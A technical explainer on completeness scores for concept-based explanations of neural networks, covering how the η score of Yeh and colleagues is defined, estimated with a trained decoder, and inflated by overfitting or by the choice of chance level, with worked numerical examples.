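# Completeness scores for concept-based explanations: how they are computed, divided among concepts, inflated, and used

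## What completeness scores measure and why they were introduced

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's behavior using a list of concepts, which are properties a person could name, such as stripes in a photograph or negative wording in a film review. A completeness score measures how much of the model's accuracy a predictor can recover when its only information about each input is how strongly each listed concept is present. A score of 1 means the concepts support predictions as accurate as the model's own, and a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced the score in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper in explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models understandable to people.

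Earlier methods rated concepts one at a time. Yeh and colleagues pointed out that an analyst could have ten highly rated concepts and still have far too little to understand the model's predictions. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of zebras, horses, cows and tigers, with equal numbers of each, and never makes a mistake. An analyst correctly reports that stripes, hooves and grass all matter to it. But in these photographs horses and cows both have hooves, lack stripes and stand on grass, so those three concepts can't distinguish them, and half the photographs show one or the other. Some other property, perhaps a mane, separates horses from cows, and checking the listed concepts one by one would never reveal that this property is missing from the list.

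The problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. Three yes-or-no concepts can sort photographs into at most eight groups, so they could identify at most eight of the fifty classes in the animal dataset that Yeh and colleagues used. If the classes are equally common, that limits accuracy to 16 percent.

### Concepts inside a network

A neural network computes its prediction in layers. For each input, an intermediate layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most concept-based methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, called the concept vector. The concept score measures how far an input's activations extend along that direction. For example, a photograph of a zebra should score high along the "stripes" direction, and a photograph of a horse should score low.

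Concept vectors can represent named or discovered concepts. For a named concept, a person chooses the property in advance and supplies labeled examples of it. For a discovered concept, an algorithm searches the activations for recurring directions, and a person then inspects the inputs that score highest on each one and tries to name it. When Yeh and colleagues ran their discovery algorithm on the fifty animal classes, one direction matched patches of grass, so the "grass" entry in the running example has a real counterpart. This direction mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which they attributed to all three appearing in prairie.

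Named concepts can also be part of the model itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of named concepts, then use a label predictor to map those concepts alone to the label. One network identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape. If an analyst explaining a finished classifier forgets "mane", only the explanation is worse and the classifier still tells horses from cows, whereas a bottleneck model without "mane" gets them wrong.

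*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) covers all these cases with one definition of a concept, as a function that gives each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

### When concept scores are enough

Yeh and colleagues based completeness on the statistical idea of a sufficient statistic. A summary of some data is sufficient for a question if, once you have the summary, the data add nothing toward the answer. For example, the number of heads in a hundred flips is sufficient for estimating how biased a coin is, because the order of the flips adds nothing. In a concept explanation, the photograph is the data, the concept scores are the summary, and the question is what the classifier will predict.

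Information theory gives this a precise form. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the average uncertainty about a quantity $Y$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Four equally common animals make two bits. Write $C$ for the concept scores and $H(Y \mid C)$ for the uncertainty about the animal that remains once they are known. The mutual information between animal and scores is the drop in uncertainty:

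$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

In the running example, the three concepts identify every zebra and every tiger. For the other half of the photographs, horse and cow are equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits over all the photographs and the mutual information is 1.5 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures what the whole input $X$ would still add for someone who already has the concept scores:

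$$I(Y;X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

The photograph is enough to identify the animal, so the last term is zero and the answer is half a bit. The list lacks that half bit of information, and adding "mane" would supply it. Concept scores are sufficient when this quantity is zero. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines a sufficient representation the same way for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses the same expression to state what concept bottleneck models implicitly assume about their concepts. He argues that real datasets rarely satisfy this assumption, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. His example is a set of animal concepts without "scales", which leaves a model with no proper way to recognize a reptile.

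A completeness score expresses the shortfall in terms of accuracy instead of bits. Given stripes, hooves and grass, the best possible guesser names 75 percent of the animals correctly. Chance gives 25 percent and the classifier gets 100 percent, so the score is (75 − 25) / (100 − 25), or two thirds. Accuracy is a coarser measure than bits. Suppose a photograph is 70 percent likely to show a horse, and learning whether there is a fence in the background changes that to 80 or 60 percent. The fence carries information, but the best guess is "horse" either way, so accuracy doesn't change.

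The definition also has to specify whether $Y$ is the true label or the model's own output, which differ when the model makes a mistake. Yeh and colleagues motivate their score by asking whether the concepts are sufficient for the model's output, but they compute it by counting correct labels. Kůr and colleagues define completeness by how closely the concepts can reproduce the model's outputs.

Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of concepts, and a sum of scores for individual concepts can be a very poor measure of it. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose input is a row of independent fair coin flips and whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If each flip is a concept, knowing all but one of them allows no better than a chance guess at the output, so that set has a completeness score of 0. Adding the last flip raises the score to 1, even though any single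 flip looks useless when examined alone.

### TCAV and ACE

The best-known method for rating a single concept is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To rate the concept "stripes" for the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For each zebra photograph, the analyst then computes a directional derivative, which is the rate at which the network's "zebra" output changes as the activations move in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector,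 so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes is good evidence that the zebra output responds to stripes. But the score counts only the sign of the response, so a weak effect and a decisive one can earn the same score, and scores of 0.9 for stripes and 0.9 for hooves cannot be added together to explain the zebra output. The derivative also captures only the effect of a small step along one direction. Yeh and colleagues note that TCAV might therefore miss the concepts in their coin-flip model altogether. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) add in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the critical one has never been found.

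TCAV also depends on someone thinking of the right concepts to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed that step with an algorithm called ACE. It cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects, then passes each segment through the network and clusters segments with similar activations. After discarding outliers, it treats each cluster as a concept and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. For basketball photographs, the top-ranked concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

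ACE inherits TCAV's rating of concepts one at a time, but the paper that introduced it also tested whether the top concepts suffice. When segments were put back in order of importance on 1,000 images from 100 classes, the top five concepts were enough to reach "within 80%" of the original accuracy. When segments of a class's four most important concepts were pasted at random positions on a blank image, the network still classified more than 80 percent of these collages correctly for 20 of the classes.

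The collage check comes much closer to testing sufficiency than a TCAV score does, and it shows that sufficiency had been considered before Yeh and colleagues. However, it tests pieces of image. A scrap of zebra skin gives the network every pixel in it, including color, texture and outline, which is much more information than a single number for how striped it is. The collages therefore don't show how much could be predicted from the concept scores alone, and they don't give a set of concepts a score that an analyst could compare with another set's.

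### Enough information, actual use, and honest names

Three questions about a list like "stripes, hooves, grass" are easy to run together:

- Do the concept scores carry enough information to recover the predictions?
- Does the model use that information?
- Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A completeness score addresses only the question of enough information.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model always gives option 0 a score of 0, and gives option 1 a score of −1 when the right answer is 1 and −2 when it is 0. Option 0 always scores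 higher, so the model always picks it and is right half the time, even though the right answer can always be worked out from option 1's score.

The same thing happens in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a simple classifier could recover the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped predictions even where the classifier could recover little about the count.

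If grass helps to tell rabbits from tigers, adding grass scores to the list of concept scores can raise its completeness even when the classifier ignores the background. The completeness score relies on a decoder, a function that the analyst fits to turn concept scores back into activations, and the decoder can use the grass scores. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that such a decoder is also too complex for a person reading the explanation to work through. To find out what the model uses, the analyst has to intervene on it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does this by looking for the smallest sets of concepts that keep the model's behavior unchanged when the analyst erases all the others from its activations.

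A concept's name may not describe all the information its score carries. In the horse and cow example, the score for "hooves" might be near 0.9 for horses and near 0.8 for cows because their legs are shaped differently. The three concepts would then identify every animal, and the completeness score would rise to 1. Someone reading the list would still not know how the classifier tells a horse from a cow, because only the number labeled "hooves" reflects the difference. This is called leakage, and it can also occur in bottleneck models. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that nothing in their design explicitly keeps unrelated information out of a concept's representation. Discovered concepts may also make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues remark that a very high completeness score for such concepts may mean that the network bases its decisions on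 things people would find hard to understand.

### Other meanings of "completeness"

Attribution methods assign each pixel or word a share of the credit for one prediction. For these methods, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses "completeness" to mean that the shares must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image. Kůr and colleagues call this "attribution completeness" and distinguish it from "model completeness", the kind that Yeh and colleagues' score measures.

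Researchers who trace circuits, the subsets of a network's components responsible for some behavior, use "complete" in yet another sense. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call a circuit complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task. Finding every component is difficult because some of those they found copy the right name only when the researchers disable the ones that normally do so. They call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, and of their terms, this is the closest to what a completeness score measures.

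## How the completeness score is defined

Yeh and colleagues settled on their definition in the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. They convert each input into concept scores, convert the scores back into activations, and count how often the network still gives the right answer. Their first draft, *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), proposed two other definitions.

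### From an input to its concept scores

The analyst splits the network at an intermediate layer. The lower part, $\Phi$, turns an input $x$ into activations $\Phi(x)$. The upper part, $h$, turns activations into a probability for each class, so the whole model is $f(x) = h(\Phi(x))$. Yeh and colleagues advise starting with the layer closest to the prediction and moving down until the user is happy, because higher layers encode more abstract concepts and lower layers more specific ones. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that happiness is an "extremely subjective" measure. A completeness score applies only to the chosen layer, and the same list of concepts may score differently at another.

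Many networks process an input in overlapping parts, and the method keeps those parts separate. Yeh and colleagues use the image classifier VGG-16 as an example. Its fifth convolution layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells with 512 activations each, and each cell responds to a 164-by-164-pixel square of the 224-by-224 image. One image therefore has $T = 49$ parts, $x_1$ to $x_{49}$, and each part has its own activation vector $\phi(x_t)$ with $d = 512$ entries. In the film-review experiment, a part is ten consecutive words. If every activation depends on the whole input, $T$ is 1.

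The analyst then does three things to each part:

1. Take the inner product of $\phi(x_t)$ with each of the $m$ concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. All these vectors have length 1, so the inner product runs from −1 to 1 and is largest when the two directions coincide.
2. Replace every value below a threshold $\beta$ with 0.
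3. Divide the $m$ remaining values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that the list itself has length 1.

Joining the lists for all $T$ parts gives the concept scores of the whole input, $v_c(x)$, which contain $T \times m$ numbers.

Suppose one cell of a zebra photograph has inner products of 0.6 with "stripes", 0.1 with "hooves" and 0.3 with "grass", and the threshold is 0.2. Trimming sets the 0.1 to 0, and normalizing then turns the three values into about 0.89, 0 and 0.45.

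Yeh and colleagues set inner products below a threshold to zero because a large inner product means that a part is close to a concept, while a small one means only that it isn't, and differences among small values are meaningless. According to their appendix, they used thresholds of 0.2 for a set of synthetic images, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for animal photographs. A threshold of 0 removes only negative values. On the synthetic images, completeness stayed above 0.93 for every threshold they tried between 0 and 0.3.

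The normalization is meant for numerical stability, but it also discards information. A cell with inner products of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 would get the same scores as the cell above, although it matches both stripes and grass more strongly. If grass is the only concept above the threshold, its score becomes 1 whether the match was weak or perfect. The final scores therefore measure how strongly a concept is present relative to the others on the list.

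Joining the scores from each part of the photograph keeps information about location that the list of concepts doesn't show. Three concepts on the VGG-16 grid give 147 numbers per photograph, which record where the stripes, hooves and grass are. The limit of eight groups for three yes-or-no concepts therefore doesn't apply, and the scores might even be enough to distinguish a horse from a cow by how the hooves are spaced.

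Later papers changed the normalization and threshold steps. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) keeps the normalization and omits the threshold. Yeh and colleagues dropped both in their 2022 book chapter on human-centered explanations and used the plain inner products. Two papers can therefore compute completeness for the same concept vectors and model from different concept scores.

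### From concept scores to η

The upper part of the network expects activations, so the analyst needs a decoder $g$ that maps the $T \times m$ concept scores back to $T \times d$ activations. In the VGG-16 case it would expand 147 numbers into 25,088. The analyst feeds the result to $h$, takes the most probable class as the answer, and compares it with the label. The completeness score is

$$\eta_f(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P_{x,y\sim V}\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\right] - a_r}{P_{x,y\sim V}\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\right] - a_r}$$

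- $V$ is the validation set, a collection of inputs $x$ with their labels $y$.
- $h_{y'}(\cdot)$ and $f_{y'}(\cdot)$ are the probabilities for class $y'$, and $\arg\max_{y'}$ picks the class with the highest probability.
- $P[\,y = \dots]$ is the share of validation inputs for which that class equals $y$. In the numerator this is the accuracy of the prediction from concept scores, and in the denominator it is the accuracy of the original model.
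- $\sup_g$ stands for the best accuracy that any decoder $g$ can reach.
- $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing.

Take a classifier with ten equally common classes, so that chance is 0.10. The model is right 90 percent of the time, and the best decoder recovers an accuracy of 0.82 from the concept scores. Then

$$\eta = \frac{0.82 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = \frac{0.72}{0.80} = 0.90$$

The concepts recover nine tenths of the model's accuracy above chance. With two equally common classes, chance would be 0.50, and the same accuracies of 0.82 and 0.90 would give 0.32 / 0.40, or 0.80. Subtracting chance matters most for weak concept lists. A recovered accuracy of 0.30 in the ten-class problem is a third of the model's accuracy, but η is only 0.25.

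Adding a concept to a list can never lower η, because the definition uses the best possible decoder. A decoder can always ignore the new scores and rescale the old ones to their previous values.

### When one concept is missing

Yeh and colleagues use the coin-flip model to illustrate why they need a completeness score. The model outputs 1 when an odd number of flips came up 1, a function called XOR ("exclusive or"). Its intermediate layer copies the input.

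With three flips, suppose an analyst has found the first two concepts, which are 1 and 0 for some input. If the third flip is 0, the row contains one 1 and the output is 1. If it is 1, the row contains two 1s and the output is 0. Both cases are equally likely, so the best guess is right half the time. The same is true for the other three combinations of the first two flips, so the recovered accuracy equals chance and η is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. With ten flips, nine of the ten concepts still score 0.

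η is therefore not the share of the relevant concepts that the analyst has found. The gap can also go the other way. If a model separates zebras from horses by stripes on the flank and stripes on the neck, and both are always present together, then either one alone earns a score of 1.

A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues called the XOR example more pathological than typical, since a subset of the concepts usually gives partial information. The reviewer accepted that the score reflects partial information but complained that the example doesn't demonstrate it. The synthetic images in the same paper do demonstrate it. Each image contains some of fifteen shapes, and the model answers fifteen yes-or-no questions whose answers depend only on the first five shapes. One question is whether the third shape is present, and another is the XOR of the second and third shapes. An analyst who had found only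 the third shape would answer the first of these perfectly and could only guess at the XOR. For inputs with several labels, Yeh and colleagues use the accuracy over all the individual yes-or-no answers. For these two questions, that accuracy would be 75 percent, which gives an η of 0.5.

However, the score doesn't always rise by equal amounts as concepts are added. Suppose a model outputs the majority of three fair coin flips, and each flip is a concept. Knowing one flip allows 75 percent accuracy, because the majority matches any single flip three times in four. Knowing two flips also allows only 75 percent, because they agree and settle the answer half the time, and otherwise the third flip decides. The scores for one, two and three concepts are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the second concept seems to add nothing to an analyst who considers only that one order of adding them.

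### Why the upper part stays frozen

Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for sending the concept scores through the decoder $g$ and the original $h$ rather than training a new classifier from concept scores to labels. The measurement then accounts for the architecture and parameters of the model they want to explain, and it takes much less computation because fitting changes only $g$.

The saving in computation is real, but the score depends on $h$ less than the other reason suggests, because the definition allows $g$ to be any function. For any pattern of concept scores, $g$ can output activations that make $h$ predict "zebra" or activations that make it predict "cow". So as long as $h$ predicts each class for some activations, $h$ and $g$ together can imitate every classifier that works from concept scores. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues describe the numerator as the accuracy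 of the best possible classifier given only the concept scores. A newly trained classifier that could be any function of the concept scores would reach the same accuracy.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, prove a special case in which both $h$ and $g$ drop out of the calculation. Their model answers yes (+1) or no (−1), and there is one concept, either present (+1) or absent (−1). Here $h(x)$ means the answer of the whole model. Scoring the decoder by how often it matches that answer, they show that the best it can do is

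$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell \in \{-1,+1\}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big| \cdot P(c(x) = \ell)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]$ is the model's average answer over the inputs whose concept value is $\ell$. Suppose 30 percent of photographs show stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 80 percent of those and for 5 percent of the rest. The average answers are 0.6 and −0.9, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.905. The same number comes from simply answering "zebra" for every striped photograph and "not zebra" for every other one, which matches the model on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95 of the photographs. The analyst only has to count, without training a decoder or opening the network.

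The frozen $h$ affects the score only when the decoder $g$ is limited, as every fitted $g$ is in practice. Yeh and colleagues suggest a linear map or a small neural network for $g$. With such a decoder, concept scores recover more accuracy if a simple function can map them to activations that $h$ classifies correctly. The score then depends partly on how the model arranges its activations, as Yeh and colleagues intended, but also on the decoder's size.

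They also describe a version without the model. Replacing $\Phi$ and $h$ with identity functions and $f(x)$ with the true label $y$ makes η measure how well the concepts explain a dataset. The first term of the denominator becomes 1, so if the recovered accuracy were again 0.82, the score would be 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80.

### Recovering labels or recovering predictions

Yeh and colleagues argue that if the concept scores are sufficient, some decoder must recover the model's prediction, so that $h(g(v_c(x))) \approx f(x)$. Their formula doesn't test whether the decoder does this, because it counts correct labels, and two predictors with the same number of correct answers can differ on many inputs.

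Suppose the model classifies 1,000 photographs and gets 100 wrong, all horses that it labels as cows. The predictor that uses concept scores gets those 100 right and makes 100 mistakes elsewhere. Both are 90 percent accurate, so η is 1, but they disagree on 200 photographs, or 20 percent. The perfect score doesn't help an analyst understand why the model labels those horses as cows, because the concept scores lead to "horse" in all 100 cases.

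Two predictors with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ can disagree on as little as the difference between the rates or as much as their sum. In the ten-class case above, with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.82, they can disagree on 8 to 28 percent of inputs. In the film-review experiment, the model is 90 percent accurate and four concepts reach a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50 percent, the recovered accuracy is 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89 percent. That is only about one point below the model's accuracy, but the two predictors might disagree on anything from 1 to 21 percent of the reviews. This problem nearly disappears for the synthetic images, where the model's accuracy is 0.999 and there are hardly any errors to explain.

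Counting true labels also means that η can exceed 1. If the decoder happens to correct some of the model's mistakes and reaches 0.92 in the ten-class case, the score is 0.82 / 0.80, or 1.025. That can't happen if the formula counts agreement with the model:

$$\eta^{\text{agree}} = \frac{\sup_g P_{x\sim V}\left[\,\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x) = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\right] - a_r}{1 - a_r}$$

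Because the model always agrees with itself, its accuracy in the denominator becomes 1, and $a_r$ becomes the chance of guessing the model's answer. If the best decoder agreed with the model on 80 percent of the 1,000 photographs, and chance were 0.10, this version would give (0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.78, where the original gives 1.

High agreement guarantees good label recovery, but the reverse does not hold. If a model is 90 percent accurate, a decoder that matches it on 95 percent of inputs must be at least 85 percent accurate. But a decoder that is also 90 percent accurate may match the model on only 80 percent of inputs. The agreement version is therefore better for explaining the model.

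Feng and colleagues explicitly set $y$ equal to the model's own output. In their example of a model that decides on loans, whether an applicant eventually repaid is irrelevant to how much the applicant's profession influenced the model's decision. The 2022 chapter by Yeh and colleagues keeps the original mismatch. Its text describes recovering the prediction, but its formula compares the answer with $y$, which the chapter elsewhere calls the label. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* describes the score as the consistency between predictions from concepts and those of the black-box model, and credits it to Yeh and colleagues, whose formula doesn't measure that consistency. Readers have to check the formula behind a reported completeness score, because the accompanying description may be of the other version.

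### Completeness for one class

A list of concepts may explain zebras well and cows badly, so Yeh and colleagues also define a score for each class $j$:

$$\eta_{f,j}(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{P_{x,y\sim V_j}\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(\hat{g}(v_c(x)))\,\right] - a_{r,j}}{P_{x,y\sim V}\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\right] - a_r}$$

Here $V_j$ contains only the validation inputs whose true label is $j$, and $a_{r,j}$ is the accuracy of random guessing on them. The analyst reuses the decoder $\hat{g}$ fitted for the overall score instead of fitting a new one for each class.

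The denominator still covers all the classes. This makes the class scores average out to the overall score when each class counts in proportion to its size, $\sum_j \frac{|V_j|}{|V|}\,\eta_{f,j} = \eta_f$. The price is that a class score isn't the fraction of the model's accuracy on that class that the concepts recover. Suppose the ten classes of the earlier case consist of five easy ones and five hard ones:

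| Classes | Model's accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Class score as defined | Score using the class's own model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Five hard | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The easy classes score above 1 even though the concepts lose some accuracy on them, and a hard class can score low even when the concepts lose none. For example, if the model recognizes only 60 percent of cows and the concepts match that, the class scores 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63. Dividing by the model's accuracy on each class would fix this, but the two scores in the last column average 0.89 instead of 0.90, so the sum would no longer be exact.

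### The two definitions in the first draft

The 2019 draft by Yeh and colleagues has no decoder. Its first definition, η⁽¹⁾, projects the activations onto the space that the concept vectors span and discards the rest. The frozen $h$ makes its prediction from this projection. The score compares the prediction loss, which measures how far the output is from the true label, with the loss of the intact model, and it equals 0 when $h$ receives only zeros. The published definition is based on this one but uses accuracy instead of loss and a fitted decoder instead of the projection.

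The second definition, η⁽²⁾, works by removal. The analyst subtracts the projection from the activations, so that $h$ receives everything except the concepts, and then measures how much the outputs still vary from input to input:

$$\eta^{(2)} = 1 - \frac{\text{var}\left(h(\Phi(x) - P(\Phi(x), c))\right)}{\text{var}\left(h(\Phi(x))\right)}$$

$P(\Phi(x), c)$ is the projection, and the variance is computed over the validation set and summed across all the outputs. If the network gives the same output for every input once the concepts are removed, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. This definition needs no labels, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model's predictions are correct. But the output could also be constant because $h$ doesn't work properly on activations unlike those it was trained on.

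Yeh and colleagues tested both definitions on synthetic images where they knew the true concepts. Searching for concept vectors that maximize η⁽¹⁾ gave a set with an η⁽¹⁾ of 1.0 and an η⁽²⁾ of 0.21. Maximizing η⁽²⁾ gave a set with an η⁽²⁾ of 1.0 and an η⁽¹⁾ of 0.0. Both sets matched the true shapes closely, with alignment scores of 0.99 and 0.94. Concepts whose removal flattens the network's output can therefore score 0 when the network has only those concepts to use. The published score measures only how well the concepts work on their own.

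## How the score is estimated from data

Nobody can search all possible decoders for the best one, so the analyst trains a single decoder, $\hat{g}$, and computes η from its accuracy. The result may be too low or too high, depending largely on which inputs the analyst uses to measure that accuracy.

### One trained decoder instead of the best one

If the ten-class model is again right 90 percent of the time and the best decoder would recover an accuracy of 0.82, the true η is 0.90. The analyst's decoder might reach only 0.78 on inputs it has never seen, which gives an estimate of (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.85. Apart from sampling error, a fixed decoder's score is a lower bound on η, because no decoder is more accurate than the best one. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their training finds only a local optimum, where small adjustments to the decoder no longer help but a very different decoder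 might do better.

A low score therefore has two possible causes. Either the concept scores lack the information, or the decoder failed to extract it.

The estimate is no longer a lower bound if the analyst measures accuracy on the inputs that trained the decoder. The decoder fits chance patterns in those inputs as well as real ones, so its accuracy on them might be 0.87, for an η of 0.96. In the extreme case, 1,000 training photographs all have different concept scores, and the decoder memorizes the label for each set of scores. It then labels all 1,000 correctly, for an η of 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, even if the scores are noise and it could only guess on new photographs.

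Taken literally, the published formula allows this. A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues pointed out that they wrote $V$ as if it were a probability distribution, when it is a set of validation inputs. The reviewer raised this as a point of notation, but if $V$ is a finite set, the best possible decoder is one that memorizes it. The 2022 chapter by Yeh and colleagues avoids the problem by defining the score with population accuracies, which the analyst estimates on validation data.

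*CEBaB* (2022), a study of how language models respond to concepts in restaurant reviews, uses a formula that picks the decoder that does best on the same finite dataset used to compute the score. Its four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) score above 0.9 for every model. That figure is a lower bound only if the decoder never saw the reviews it was tested on, which the formula doesn't require.

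Discovered concepts need the same care, because the discovery algorithm also fits the concept vectors to data. The analyst should use one set of inputs to fit the vectors and the decoder, a second to choose settings, and a third, used only once, for the final score. Yeh and colleagues trained on 26,905 animal photographs and held out 2,965. For film reviews, they trained on 37,500 and held out 12,500. Their rule is to favor interpretable concepts as strongly as possible while completeness stays high, usually above 0.95. An analyst who applies this rule to the held-out inputs and then reports the score on those same inputs has chosen the setting partly because it scored high on them.

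Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, recommend using the model's test data for a different reason: the activations should match those the model produces in operation.

With a trained decoder, a longer list of concepts can also score lower than a shorter one. The guarantee that an extra concept never lowers η holds only for the best possible decoder. A trained decoder may rely on useless concept scores and do worse on new inputs. This complicates ConceptSHAP, which compares the completeness scores of many subsets of concepts.

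### Decoder size, layer, threshold and number of concepts

Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units as the decoder. It computes 500 intermediate numbers from the concept scores, then computes the activations from those. With three concepts on the VGG-16 grid, it would have about 12.6 million weights. A larger decoder can bring the lower bound closer to η if there is enough data to train it. Otherwise, the larger size makes it easier for the decoder to memorize the training data. *CEBaB* copied the design and trained the decoder for 50 passes through the data.

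One reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues wrote that the score depends on the decoder's architecture, the number of concepts, the weights on interpretability, the layer and the threshold, but that the paper discussed only the interpretability weights. The reviewer asked especially about the decoder and the layer. Another reviewer noted that the paper had no experiment comparing layers. The first reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the paper's rating, but the second thought the concern about layers was only partly addressed.

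In their appendix, Yeh and colleagues test two interpretability weights along with the threshold. One weight pulls each concept vector toward the patches that match it best, and the other pushes the vectors apart. Completeness stayed above 0.93 on the synthetic images for weights between 0.05 and 0.3, and above 0.9 on the animal photographs for weights between 2 and 20. These ranges are fairly wide, so the high scores are unlikely to have come from a lucky choice of weights.

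Yeh and colleagues plotted completeness against the number of concepts on both image datasets, and their method scored highest among those they compared. For the animal images, they started with 70 concept vectors and dropped one of any pair that pointed in almost the same direction, which left 53. They used the same decoder design throughout, so these experiments can't show how much the scores depend on it. The choice of decoder matters, because *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026), the conference version of Kumar and Ahuja's paper, reports that earlier fitted predictors fail a simple check with random concepts.

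Niedermayer and colleagues use no decoder. They project the activations onto the space that the concept vectors span and divide the variance of the projections by the total variance of the activations. They object to η because a list of concepts can get a high score while most of what the layer represents lies outside it. Their measure is quick to compute and needs no labels, chance level or training.

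But the share of variance a concept covers can differ widely from its completeness score, η. Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently, one with a variance of 9 and the other with a variance of 1, and the model's answer depends only on the sign of the second. A concept along the first direction covers 90 percent of the variance and has an η of 0, while a concept along the second covers 10 percent and has an η of 1. Principal component analysis finds the directions that cover the most variance. Yeh and colleagues prove that these directions are the best concepts for a version of their score only under conditions they call "extremely stringent", because a small error in the activations can produce a very different output.

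### Which accuracy counts as chance

Yeh and colleagues define $a_r$ as the accuracy of random prediction and want it to put the bottom of the scale at 0. If the classes are unequal, $a_r$ has to be the accuracy of the best constant guess to do that. Without any concepts, the decoder produces the same activations for every input, so $h$ always gives the same answer and can do no better than name the most common class. The proof by Feng and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for yes-or-no answers. They show that the best decoder gives the majority answer for each value of the concept, and without a concept all the inputs form a single group.

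Suppose 90 percent of inputs belong to one class and 10 percent to another, and the model is 95 percent accurate:

| Meaning of "random prediction" | $a_r$ | η of an empty list | η of a list that recovers 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick either class with equal probability | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Pick each class as often as it occurs | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Always pick the common class | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |

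Setting $a_r$ to 0.50 would give an explanation with no concepts a score of 0.89. A list of concepts that recovers an accuracy of 0.92 would look nearly complete, although it gains only two of the five percentage points between the constant guess and the model.

The synthetic images have this problem in a milder form. Each of the five relevant shapes appears in half the images, but the answers to the fifteen questions aren't all evenly split. For example, one question is whether at least one of three shapes is present, and the answer is yes for seven images in eight. The formulas for the fifteen questions imply that always guessing the more common answer to each would be right about 64 percent of the time. If $a_r$ were 0.5, an empty list of concepts would score about 0.28.

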